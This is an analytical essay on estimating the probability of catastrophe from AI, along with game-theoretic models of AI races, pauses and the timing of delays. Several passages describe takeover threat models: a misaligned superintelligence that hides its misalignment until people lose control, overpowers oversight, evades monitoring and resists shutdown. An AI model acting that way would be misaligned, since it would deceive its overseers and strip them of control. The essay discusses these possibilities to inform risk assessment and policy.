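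AI has also progressed a great deal since 2021. Someone who is now certain that such AI will be possible, and that people will have strong incentives to build it, can replace both figures with 100%. The other four then give about 10%. So news of faster progress can at most almost double the original estimate through those two premises. The rest depends on whether alignment is hard and whether people can contain the failures, though faster progress would also leave less time to solve alignment and prepare for failures.

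### Small changes and linked steps

Multiplying six steps at 80% each gives 26%, while six steps at 90% give 53%. The result doubles, yet few people could explain why they are 90% rather than 80% sure of a claim about future AI. Carlsmith's figures are just as sensitive. Adding ten points to each of his first five premises gives 12%, and subtracting ten points gives 2%. When he tried low and high values himself, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He says his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

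The alignment researcher Rohin Shah, writing in the Alignment Newsletter, assigned his own probabilities to the premises without looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%. He later raised this to about 4% because he thought he had underestimated the chance of serious damage. Their agreement is less reassuring because both men knew the same arguments, and because Shah himself calls the difference tiny compared with the uncertainty.

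In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay for a forecasting contest, Bates argues that averages mislead when the steps are this uncertain. Bates's best estimate of the risk is about 1.6%, and he or she thinks the true risk is more likely than not below 3%. But a risk that is probably small can still be worrying. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the risk of catastrophe is 1% and a 10% chance that it is 50%. Someone who has to decide before learning which is true faces an overall risk of 5.9%.

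Steps in a chain also tend to happen together. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careless or careful with AI, and each of six steps to catastrophe has a 90% chance of happening in the careless world and a 50% chance in the careful one. Someone who considered each step separately would give it 70%, and six steps at 70% give a 12% chance of catastrophe. The correct answer is 27%, the average of 53% in the careless world and less than 2% in the careful one. Each step that happens makes it more likely that the world is careless, which raises the probability of the later steps above 70%.

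Carlsmith's method allows for connections between the premises, because each of his percentages assumes that the earlier premises are true. But he warns that people find it hard to imagine really having learned that the earlier premises are true, so they may treat the premises as less connected than they are.

A long list of premises may also bias the estimate downward. People rarely feel sure enough of a premise to give it 98%, so splitting one step into three usually makes the product smaller. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple stage fallacy. Carlsmith tried to guard against it by compressing his argument into three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He doubts that this removes much of the bias, since he was already used to the six-step version. He also notes that a short list can hide conditions that must all hold.

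One reader of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* objected that a 5% risk means being about 95% confident that no such disaster will happen by 2070. That does sound different, and one could instead build the estimate from the conditions for survival. Suppose people survive only if researchers find an alignment method that works, every leading company uses it, nobody steals a dangerous model, and three other safeguards hold. If each has an 80% chance, the chance of survival is 26% and the chance of catastrophe is 74%.

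The arithmetic is equally good in both cases. The disagreement is about whether disaster requires many failures in a row, as Carlsmith's list assumes, or only one. The July incident suggests that at least some failures are survivable, but the AI involved was far too weak to take over, so the incident can't show whether people would get a second chance with a superintelligence.

### Several routes to catastrophe

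Carlsmith leaves out misuse, dictatorship and any misaligned AI that does damage without seeking power. Even for power-seeking AI, he calls his total a lower bound, because it omits some cases. Someone might release a dangerous system by accident, for instance, or build one out of scientific curiosity when there was no strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

To combine separate risks, one multiplies the chances of avoiding each. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a permanent dictatorship is 5%, of a catastrophic attack 3%, and of a takeover by misaligned AI 8%. If these are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.92, or about 85%, which leaves about a 15% chance of at least one. Adding the risks gives 16%, which is slightly too high because it double-counts futures in which more than one occurs.

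The routes probably aren't independent, since careless development would make all of them more likely. However they are linked, the total stays between 8% and 16%. It would be 8% if the attack and the dictatorship happened only in futures where misaligned AI also took over, and 16% if each catastrophe ruled out the others, perhaps because a dictator with tight control of AI prevented attacks.

The links between the three dangers matter more when people choose a remedy. Slowing down reduces all three together if they come mostly from haste, but it could leave the danger of dictatorship much as it was if that danger depends mostly on who owns the AI.

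### From a prediction to a treaty

Yudkowsky and Soares's case also has separate steps. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, analyse it with the methods engineers use to argue that a system is safe enough to run. In their interpretation, which they published in August 2026, the book's central claim needs four others to be true:

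- Developers can reach superintelligence with current techniques.
- AI that they train this way won't be aligned with human survival.
- A misaligned superintelligence would overpower human oversight.
- The first such failure would be final, and the AI would hide its misalignment until people had lost control.

Carlsmith's premises address many of the same questions as Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, so they help to show where he disagrees with them. He gives a 40% probability both to alignment being difficult and to damage growing into disempowerment. Raising just those two figures to 95% would increase his total from 5% to 29%.

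The four claims support the prediction that superintelligence built with current techniques would cause a catastrophe. But Yudkowsky and Soares also want governments to agree to a treaty banning superintelligence. Barrett and colleagues find that the case for the treaty needs two more claims, that it is the best way to avert the catastrophe and that countries must adopt it now. They say that Yudkowsky and Soares argue for these "far less fully".

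Someone could accept the whole prediction and still reject the treaty. They might expect some countries to cheat, or hope that a different way of training AI will prove safe. They might also prefer to wait for better evidence, since a country that refuses to sign now can sign later. But waiting works only if people notice the danger in time, and the claim about hidden misalignment implies that they wouldn't. Waiting also risks an extinction that nobody could reverse, whereas a country that regrets signing can leave the treaty.

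A government doesn't have to be sure that superintelligence would kill everyone to want a treaty. People insure houses that will probably never burn down, and a government that put the chance of catastrophe at 10% could reasonably support a ban if it thought the ban would work and its downsides were acceptable. A weak step in Yudkowsky and Soares's case is a good reason to doubt that everyone would die, but it doesn't settle whether to stop development.

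Barrett and colleagues give no probabilities. They suspect that nobody could answer every serious objection to the case, and they place superintelligence in the category where evidence is weakest. Engineers judging a machine that hasn't been built can usually study earlier machines of the same kind. Superintelligence has no predecessors, so people have to rely on analogies and theory.

### Whether the numbers deserve any trust

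In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) conclude that governments should not base decisions on these estimates. They don't object to such forecasts as an academic exercise, but they argue that a forecaster who wants to convince a sceptic needs past cases, a reliable theory or a proven record, and that nobody has any of these for extinction from AI.

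An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form a reference class. Extinction from AI has no reference class. People have tried to use animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as one, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

A good theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that caused a global catastrophe, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can use them to work out how rare the large ones are. There is no comparable theory of AI. Some researchers have estimated how much compute AGI would need by comparing it with the human brain, but even a correct estimate would not show whether people could control it. The physicist Max Tegmark and his colleagues have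 tried to calculate the chance that oversight of a stronger AI system fails.

Without past cases or a theory, people have to rely on judgement, and discussion does little to reduce their disagreement. Few participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament changed their minds over several months, even though they could earn money by persuading others.

Forecasting records are also very weak evidence of how well someone judges tiny risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster would exaggerate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet under a common scoring method, showing reliably that the other forecaster was better would take around a hundred million forecasts.

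Asking more experts may not make an estimate more accurate, because averaging removes only the errors that differ from person to person. Suppose each of 1,000 experts is typically wrong by 20 percentage points. If their errors are independent, the average will typically be wrong by less than one point. If a quarter of the variance in their errors comes from an assumption they all share, the average will typically be wrong by about ten points, and asking a million experts would barely reduce that error.

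Narayanan and Kapoor think the shared errors probably make the estimates too high. People who believe AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and within AI safety a high P(doom) can be a way to show commitment. Carlsmith acknowledges a similar problem, since he talks about AI risk mostly with friends and colleagues who already worry about it. People who build AI for a living could be biased toward low estimates.

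Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a liberal democracy shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that restricts the open release of AI models, for example, owes an explanation to the people and companies who would have benefited. It can't give that explanation if it relies on a probability and the forecaster can't explain where the number came from.

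### Deciding without an exact number

A government that refuses to use a probability must still decide whether to let companies build AI as fast as they like, and its decision implies a judgement about whether the risk is small enough to accept. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves mention that governments don't worry much about alien invasions. That is sensible only because an invasion is very unlikely, and no reference class supports that judgement either.

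The political objection has a similar problem, because letting development continue could also impose the controversial belief that the risk is acceptable on people who reject it. A fair policy has to consider the people who might die because of an AI system as well as the people who want to build or use it.

Governments can compare a range of estimates with the level of risk at which a policy becomes worthwhile. Suppose a particular slowdown is worthwhile if the risk is above 2%. That threshold would depend on what is lost by delaying and how much the delay reduces the risk. Someone whose range is 5% to 40% can support the slowdown without narrowing it, and someone whose range is 0.001% to 0.1% can oppose it. Carlsmith's range of 1% to 40% includes the threshold, so he would have to work out which premises determine whether the risk is above or below 2%.

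A critic could reasonably reply that an honest range would run from almost zero to 50% or more, and would therefore include nearly any threshold. Such a wide range still supports measures that are worth having even if the risk is small, such as outside testing and better security. A permanent ban is much harder to justify on this basis, because it would give up a great deal if the risk were tiny.

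Governments could also base decisions on what AI can do, which people can at least partly test. According to Axios, the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that current systems can't cause humanity to lose control. They would first have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight and resisting shutdown. A law could require developers to stop when a model passed certain tests of these abilities. Governments wouldn't need to agree on a P(doom) to pass such a law, but they would still have to decide which results were dangerous enough to require stopping.

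The probability also depends on what people do next. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) points out that developers choose how carefully to train a model, how closely to examine it and whether to hold it back when something looks wrong. So he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, and he thinks the right choices can make the risks very small.

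Amodei is right that the risk isn't fixed, so a government needs one estimate of the risk with a policy and another without it. If a slowdown would cut the risk from 12% to 7%, its benefit is a reduction of five percentage points.

Amodei's claim that the right choices could make the risks very small is harder to support. It assumes that somebody can find an alignment method that works. Choosing to be careful doesn't make alignment easier, though it would give people more time to discover that a method was failing. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible, but a company that makes all the right choices could still be in danger from a rival that doesn't.

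## Why racing raises the risk

A race pushes developers to take more risk than they would if they decided together. Careful work takes time, and the winner gets most of the reward, so a developer who skips it gets the full benefit of moving faster. That developer suffers only part of the damage from a disaster, because a disaster harms everyone.

Suppose two companies compete for a market worth $100 billion. Skipping a three-month safety test would raise one company's chance of winning by 20 percentage points but add a 1% chance of a disaster that costs the world $10 trillion. On average, the company gains $20 billion and the world loses $100 billion. But a company can't lose more than it owns, so if it is worth $100 billion, its own expected loss is only $1 billion, and it skips the test. Its rival reasons the same way, and once both have skipped the test, neither is more likely to win than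 before, but a disaster is more likely.

Racing also leaves less time to find problems. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out that if AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation before the next one replaces it. Safety tests also become much less useful, because finding that a model is dangerous only helps if the developer can hold it back without falling too far behind competitors. Parliaments and diplomats have less time to respond too, since their work doesn't speed up with AI development.

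Companies in a close race have a strong incentive to use their automated researchers to make AI more capable rather than safer. This weakens the argument, made by people who favour racing, that stronger AI will speed up safety research too.

### Knowing how close a rival is

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early mathematical model of an AI race, found that teams can become more dangerous when they know more about each other. Each team chooses how many precautions to take. Its score rises with its ability and falls with its precautions, and the team with the highest score wins. A winner that took 70% of the possible precautions has a 70% chance of building safe AI and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. Teams also feel some degree of "enmity" toward each other, and at the maximum, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

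In the model, the risk of disaster depends on what the teams know about each other. Take the case of two teams with maximum enmity, where ability can add up to two points to a team's score and dropping every precaution adds one. If neither team knows its own ability or the other's, both take full precautions and the risk is zero. If each team knows only its own ability, the risk is 33%. If each knows both teams' abilities, it is 42%.

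A team that learns it is weak cuts precautions to make up for it. If the teams can also see each other's ability, a leader that is far ahead can be careful, but a leader with a close rival has to cut precautions until the rival no longer gains by cutting its own.

More teams usually raise the risk, and less enmity always lowers it. With five teams that know nothing about anyone's ability, the risk in the same example is 60%, but it falls to 20% if enmity halves. More information usually raises the risk too, but there are exceptions. For example, when ability matters little and enmity is low, the risk can be lower if teams know everyone's ability than if they know only their own.

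Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy also makes it harder for teams to build trust and reach agreements, which weakens the apparent argument for it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that openness helps two firms keep to a safe pace. A firm that can hide its progress gains more by cheating, because it can build a large lead before its rival reacts.

The two models differ because the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their precautions once, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can watch each other and change speed at any time. Real companies can respond to each other, so openness probably helps when they are trying to slow down together. If they don't intend to slow down, news that a rival is close could still make them more reckless.

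### When a pause serves a state's own interest

Critics of a ban on superintelligence often argue that no state would keep to one, because each would do better by racing whatever its rival did. Roussel and colleagues test this claim with their model of two states, each of which makes its choice only once. The result depends on four quantities:

- The capability gap is how far one state is ahead in things like computing power, research and wealth.
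- The winner's advantage runs from 0, where the loser benefits as much as the winner, to 1, where the loser gets nothing.
- The cost of lost control, C, compares a catastrophe with a safe win, which has a value of 1. If C is 5, losing control is five times as bad as winning safely is good.
- Technological uncertainty is how unsure people are about what it takes to build superintelligence. The more uncertain they are, the less a head start or a burst of speed decides who wins.

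Roussel and colleagues assume that a winner that raced has a 15% chance of losing control and that a winner that paused has none. So a state that "pauses" in their model is still developing superintelligence, only more slowly, and can still build it first.

In a simplified example of their model, a safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 0 and a catastrophe −C. If the winner raced, it loses control 15% of the time. A state that races alone wins 80% of the time, and the two states have equal chances of winning if both race or neither does.

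| What the two states do | This state's chance of winning | Chance of catastrophe | This state's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 50% | 0% | 0.5 |
| This state races, its rival pauses | 80% | 12% | 0.68 − 0.12C |
| This state pauses, its rival races | 20% | 12% | 0.2 − 0.12C |
| Both race | 50% | 15% | 0.425 − 0.15C |

If both race, for instance, this state wins half the time and stays in control in 85% of those cases, so it has a 42.5% chance of a safe win. The chance of catastrophe is 15% whoever wins, so the average payoff is 0.425 − 0.15C.

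If the rival pauses, racing raises this state's chance of a safe win from 50% to 68% but adds a 12% chance of catastrophe. If a safe win is worth 1 and a catastrophe does harm C, racing is better only if 0.18 > 0.12C, or C < 1.5.

If the rival races, racing as well raises the chance of a safe win from 20% to 42.5%. It adds only three percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, because the rival is already creating most of the danger. Racing is therefore better if C, the harm of a catastrophe relative to the value of a safe win, is below 7.5 (0.225 > 0.03C).

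When C is below 1.5, the states face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does best by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both paused. If C is 1, for example, each gets 0.275 when both race and 0.5 when both pause. When C is between 1.5 and 7.5, each state does best by copying the other, so mutual racing and mutual pausing are both stable. When C is above 7.5, each does best by pausing, even if the other races.

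In what Roussel and colleagues call "Preemption", both states race; in "Trust", each copies the other; and in "Safe Harmony", both pause. In "Trust", states that want to pause mainly need to convince each other that they will, and verification can help them do that.

They also describe a fourth world, "Subversion", in which the leading state pauses and the lagging one races. Suppose the leader would win 80% of the time if both states did the same thing, but the laggard could get an even chance by racing alone. If C is 2.7, the laggard gains more from the better odds than it loses from the danger. The leader pauses anyway, because that cuts the chance of catastrophe from 15% to 7.5%, which is worth more to it than protecting its lead.

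### How much the numbers matter

The example shows that racing isn't always in a state's interest, but the cutoffs change a lot with the assumptions. If a racing winner lost control only 5% of the time, rather than the assumed 15%, the cutoffs would rise from 1.5 and 7.5 to 6.5 and 27.5. At 30%, they would fall to 0.25 and 2.5. So people who disagree about how dangerous AI is will also disagree about whether a state should pause.

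The cutoffs in the original example also depend on the assumption that pausing removes all risk. If a winner that paused still had a 5% chance of losing control, the cutoffs would be about 2.6 and 11.8. A pause is worth less if nobody finds a reliable alignment method during it.

Other changes make pausing more attractive. If the loser of a safe race got 0.3 instead of nothing, perhaps because it shared in the new medicines, the cutoffs would fall to 0.75 and about 5. If racing alone gave a state only a 65% chance of winning, because nobody really knew how to build superintelligence, the cutoffs would fall to about 0.5 and 1.4.

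On the other hand, if a state that raced alone were certain to win, no catastrophe would be bad enough to make its rival pause. The racing state would win and create the same 15% risk anyway, so pausing wouldn't reduce the expected harm. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses this kind of reasoning to argue that rivals will race however large the catastrophe would be. That conclusion is too pessimistic if one side's restraint lowers the risk even a little, but the reasoning explains why stopping alone can seem pointless to people who are quite afraid of AI.

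### What the models leave out

Governments decide whether to race based on how bad they think losing control would be, and they may be badly wrong. Suppose a safe win is worth 1 and losing control is worth −10, but both governments think losing control is worth only −1. They will race, and each will get an average payoff of about −1.1 instead of the 0.5 it could have had if both had paused. If only one government underestimates the danger, it will race while the other pauses, and both will face a 12% chance of catastrophe.

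Roussel and colleagues think governments are becoming more worried. They cite the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023, and the AI safety institutes that several governments set up afterwards. But most of their evidence about governments is from 2023 and 2024. Rendall and colleagues report that the Trump administration has since cited the danger of falling behind as a reason not to regulate AI. Worry among scientists and voters doesn't automatically lead a president to give more weight to a catastrophe, especially if an election is close and the catastrophe seems distant.

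Besides racing or pausing, a state could keep developing AI while spending much more on safety, which Roussel and colleagues suggest might be the best choice under some conditions. Their model has only two states and ends when one of them builds superintelligence. In reality, the loser might carry on and build a dangerous system of its own, and other countries might join in. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 count of 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, some of which dismissed safety concerns. If many developers disagree about what is safe, the least cautious one may determine how much danger everyone faces.

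Fudenberg and Koh's model is more realistic in that firms can speed up or slow down at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and if AI gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. They can keep to a safe pace if the danger outweighs what they would gain by speeding up together. But racing also remains stable until the danger outweighs the larger gain one firm gets from its own extra speed. So there is again a middle range of danger in which either racing or a safe pace can last.

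To keep to this pace, a firm that is ahead may have to give up its lead by waiting for its rival to catch up. In one example, a leader that slowed down while its rival kept racing earned about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start. Fudenberg and Koh also find that a leader won't wait if safety research is already too far behind, because the wait would be too long. If that applies to real companies, an agreement to slow down becomes harder to reach the longer they put it off.

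Companies may also have less to fear from a catastrophe than states. Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms care only about their own lost profits. In the simplified example, a company that would go bankrupt if it lost the race might see a catastrophe as no worse than losing. C would then be zero, and the company would always race. Executives and employees would die if AI killed everyone, so many of them presumably care about more than profits. Even so, a company has less reason to be careful than a government that counts the lives of all its citizens.

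*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting the industry's resources among more developers shifts those resources towards speed. Mergers might therefore slow a race, though they would also concentrate power.

### People in a simulated race

Experiments can test whether people behave as the models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people for a game of at least five rounds. In each round, players chose either safe development, which advanced them one step, or unsafe development, which advanced them one and a half. Unsafe development also gave a larger immediate reward but increased the player's risk of a setback after winning or drawing the race.

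The researchers had expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference. People's general willingness to take risks didn't predict their choices either. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that players were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so. In the fullest statistical models, an opponent's unsafe choice multiplied the odds that a player would choose unsafe development by about 1.8 to 1.9.

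The evidence for the claim in the title is weaker. Being ahead made unsafe play less likely in one of the full models, but the effect was barely statistically significant and disappeared when the researchers left out players' first choices. They also hadn't planned these analyses in advance. The setback harmed only the player who took the risk, so the game couldn't show how people behave when a failure harms everyone. The game does give some support to the idea that recklessness spreads from one competitor to another.

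### Losing, war and loss of control

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to superintelligence would expose the United States to three dangers. The United States could lose the race, since at most one country can win and nobody can guarantee which, or the race could start a war. Both dangers are familiar from earlier arms races. The third danger, which is new, is that humanity could lose control of AI altogether, in which case the country that built superintelligence first would lose as well.

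A race could make war more likely by pushing armed forces to automate. Faster weapons leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis, and a state that is falling behind might be tempted to let a machine decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Several nuclear powers have given assurances that they won't do this, but the Soviet Union had a system called "dead hand" to automate launch decisions.

AI power is also hard to measure. Each side in an arms race can estimate how many missiles the other has, but it can't easily tell how good the other's AI is or whether its own computers have already been hacked. Both sides could therefore enter a war expecting to win.

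A state might also attack before its rival gets superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues give good reasons to doubt this. Many leaders would dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and bombing a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons would be extremely dangerous. They think an attack would become more likely if AI were visibly improving itself rapidly. Tension over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, adds to the danger.

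The fear of falling behind can also make people accept a greater risk of losing control of AI. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who compare this attitude to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". The three worry that officials could tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable.

Winning the race may also be worth less than racers think. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that dominating other countries might take a lead of 15 generations of AI rather than one. If so, the winner would have to stay ahead for a long time while its rivals tried to copy, steal or sabotage its work. They say that AI companies generally reach only the second or third of five levels of security, and that only the highest would stop a determined attack by a powerful state. If a leader can't protect its models, its rivals may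 therefore benefit from its progress too.

### Whether China is racing

Rendall and colleagues claim that China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. In earlier work, two of them gave several reasons to doubt that any such race had begun by July 2025. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI, researchers still moved between leading companies and countries, and developers let anyone download many of the best models. A government that saw AI as a decisive weapon would probably try to change all this.

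Some evidence does point to interest in superintelligence in China. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, has announced a plan to work towards superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. The American Enterprise Institute cites this plan in its case against stopping alone. Rendall and colleagues also cite an October 2025 NBC News report that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence.

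The Alibaba plan shows that at least one large Chinese company takes superintelligence seriously, but it is much weaker evidence about the Chinese government, since Alibaba has commercial reasons to invest in AI. Open models are also ambiguous evidence, because a country that is behind might release its models to win users and weaken the leaders. In *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026) mentions that critics in Beijing denounced Amodei's call for pacing as a "Cold War playbook". They might have wanted to keep racing, or just distrusted an American plan that would keep limits on chip sales to China.

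China probably isn't in an all-out race, though it could have a secret programme. The American government has been more open than China's about wanting to win. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first, and the government's AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title. American companies can benefit from talk of a race. OpenAI, for example, has argued that some rules, such as those on copyright, would hurt America's chances against China.

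A country can start a race by assuming that one has already begun. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate this with payoffs for two rivals. Each gets 3 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But with these payoffs, racing is never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races. Their case therefore depends on whether a country can influence its rival's choice.

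Suppose the rival has an 80% chance of holding back if the first state does, but only a 20% chance if the first state races. Holding back then gives an average payoff of 2.4, and racing gives 1.4. If the rival's choice doesn't depend on what the first state does, racing is better unless the rival is certain to hold back. These averages are only illustrative, because the payoffs just rank the outcomes. Evidence about China matters so much because American restraint could prevent a race if China is still deciding, but would achieve much less if China has already decided to race.

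None of this removes the danger from competition between companies. American laboratories can push each other into taking risks even if China does nothing.

### The race to the top

Amodei thinks competition can also make companies safer. He uses "Race to the Top" to mean that a company shows others that responsible practices are possible and gives them a reason to adopt them, not that it builds safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

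Recruitment is his main example. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few recruits do this, other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. Customers and journalists can sometimes apply similar pressure, and once a company publishes a safety method, its rivals can use it too.

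Precautions slow careful companies down less if being careful also attracts better researchers and more customers. This is a real objection to the race models, which treat safety mostly as a disadvantage. Embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's, could be one such precaution. Anthropic committed to them on its own, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence later recommended similar steps across the industry.

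However, Amodei gives only his own account of how well this works, and he runs a company that benefits from a reputation for safety. Goertzel thinks the sincere worry of people like Amodei is "thoroughly tangled up with crass self-interest". Amodei's claim may still be true, but independent evidence would be more convincing, such as a record of which practices spread and whether they reduced accidents.

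Amodei also admits the race to the bottom is "very real" and that his strategy has a drawback. A company can influence its rivals more when it is in the lead, but taking the lead also speeds up the whole field. He now wants legislation to pace development, which suggests he doesn't think good examples are enough. Publishing test results takes little effort and everyone can see it, so recruits and customers can reward a company for doing it. They are less likely to make up for what a company loses by holding back its best model for six months while a rival sells one just as good.

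## What a delay would buy and what it would cost

Slowing down would do harm even if no rival took advantage of it. Better AI might cure diseases, and some of the people who need those cures would die waiting. A delay is justified only if it reduces the chance of catastrophe enough to outweigh that harm, which depends on what people do with the time.

### What the time is for

Most advocates of a slowdown want time for alignment research. Researchers would look for training methods that keep AI honest even when nobody can check its work. They would also work on interpretability, which means examining a model's internal calculations to identify its goals. Evaluators also need time to design tests that a model can't recognise as tests.

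In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) hopes AI will do much of the alignment research, because human researchers are scarce and slow. (He works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity.) If he is right, a slowdown has to leave researchers with capable models and enough computing power to run them. Closing the data centres would give researchers more time, but they would get much less done each month.

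Yudkowsky and Soares would use the time to make people cleverer, because they doubt that people are clever enough now to solve alignment. Carlsmith expects this to take more than a decade, because somebody has to develop the methods, apply them and then wait for the enhanced people to do the research. Copying human brains into computers might get round some of these limits, but he cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work on it directly.

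Companies also need time to improve their security. A company gains little by holding back a dangerous model if thieves copy the model, because the company will then be in a close race with someone who never agreed to wait. This is a large part of Christiano's case for slowing down now so that companies can slow down more sharply later. Carlsmith calls preparing for a later slowdown "building the brakes". Christiano thinks that if a company built a very powerful model today and delayed its release, the model might well leak, and the company might not notice when things started to go wrong.

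Governments could use a delay to pass laws, hire inspectors and work out how to check one another's compliance. But it is hard to know when they have done enough. Carlsmith also warns that power could become more concentrated during a pause.

If nobody uses the time, a delay only postpones the disaster, but everyone still gets the extra years of life.

### A break-even sum

About 60 million people die each year. If AI could prevent a share f of those deaths, a ten-year delay would lose 600 million × f lives. Extinction would kill about 8.2 billion people, so each percentage point that a delay takes off the risk saves 82 million lives on average. A ten-year delay therefore saves as many lives as it loses if it lowers the risk of extinction by about 7.3 × f percentage points.

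The value of f is probably well below 1. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, but the cures would still arrive gradually, and many people would die before they got them. AI would also save nobody if it killed everyone. If f is 0.3, the delay has to lower the risk by 2.2 percentage points. The required reduction is smaller still if narrow AI provides some of the cures during the delay.

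This calculation counts every death equally. Most people who die in a given year are old, so an ordinary cure might give them ten more years, while extinction would take about 40 years from the average person. Counting years of life instead of lives lowers the break-even point to about 1.8 points × f. But if AI could stop ageing and let people live for many centuries, an 80-year-old would lose nearly as many years as a child by dying. The break-even point would then return to about 7.3 points × f, and f would be higher because AI would also prevent deaths from old age.

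Counting future generations favours delay, because extinction would also prevent them from being born. If the next 100 billion people count as much as people alive today, the break-even point falls to about 0.55 points × f.

The reduction in AI risk needed to justify a delay doesn't keep falling towards zero as one counts more future people, because something else could end humanity during the delay. Carlsmith assumes a 0.1% chance each year of an existential catastrophe from other causes, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. If safe superintelligence would remove that danger, waiting ten years lowers humanity's chance of survival by about one percentage point, however many future people one counts.

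Carlsmith concludes that waiting another year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by 0.1 to 1 percentage points. He thinks each year of delay could quite easily achieve this for a few years, though maybe not for decades. He also criticises advocates who would wait for a formal proof of safety or an extremely thorough consensus. Once the risk from AI is down to 1%, another year of research has to remove a tenth of that risk to make up for the other dangers.

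### Bostrom's case for a short delay

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery. A patient who refuses the operation will die of the disease, while one who waits might get a safer operation or die before it. Bostrom considers only the interests of people now alive, and says a full answer would have to consider other things too.

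He first compares building superintelligence immediately with never building it. The average person now has about 40 years left. He assumes that with superintelligence, everyone could keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live another 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that AI kills everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, so any risk below about 97% is acceptable. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

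The 97% limit is a poor guide to what people would choose. At that risk, people would live 42 more years on average, but each would have a 97% chance of dying at once and a 3% chance of living for 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would accept those odds. Bostrom writes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying, and a later version of his model gives less weight to each additional year.

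Bostrom's more useful question is how long to wait if research gradually makes AI safer. Suppose the chance of extinction is 20% and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting a year lowers it by two percentage points. But Bostrom assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, and about four fifths of them would have lived to benefit from superintelligence without the delay, so waiting a year also deprives about 2% of people of that benefit. The best delay is therefore only eight months, after which the launch still has a 19% chance of killing everyone.

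Bostrom's formula for the best delay is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p is the initial risk, r is the rate at which it falls, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the result is negative, it is best not to wait at all.

Carlsmith objects that an annual death rate of 2.5% is too high. Bostrom gets it from the average of 40 years left to live, as though people were equally likely to die in each of those years. But most deaths will come much later, and only about 0.75% of people die each year. Putting 0.75% into Bostrom's formula gives much longer delays.

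| Initial risk of extinction | Yearly fall in that risk | Best delay if 2.5% die each year (Bostrom) | Best delay if 0.75% die each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | A tenth | None | None |
| 20% | A tenth | 8 months | 11 years |
| 50% | A tenth | 9 years | 20 years |
| 5% | Half | 7 months | 2.4 years |
| 20% | Half | 2.6 years | 4.4 years |
| 50% | Half | 3.9 years | 5.7 years |

The longest delays in the last column are somewhat too long, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. Still, Carlsmith's correction lengthens the delay from months to about a decade if the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year.

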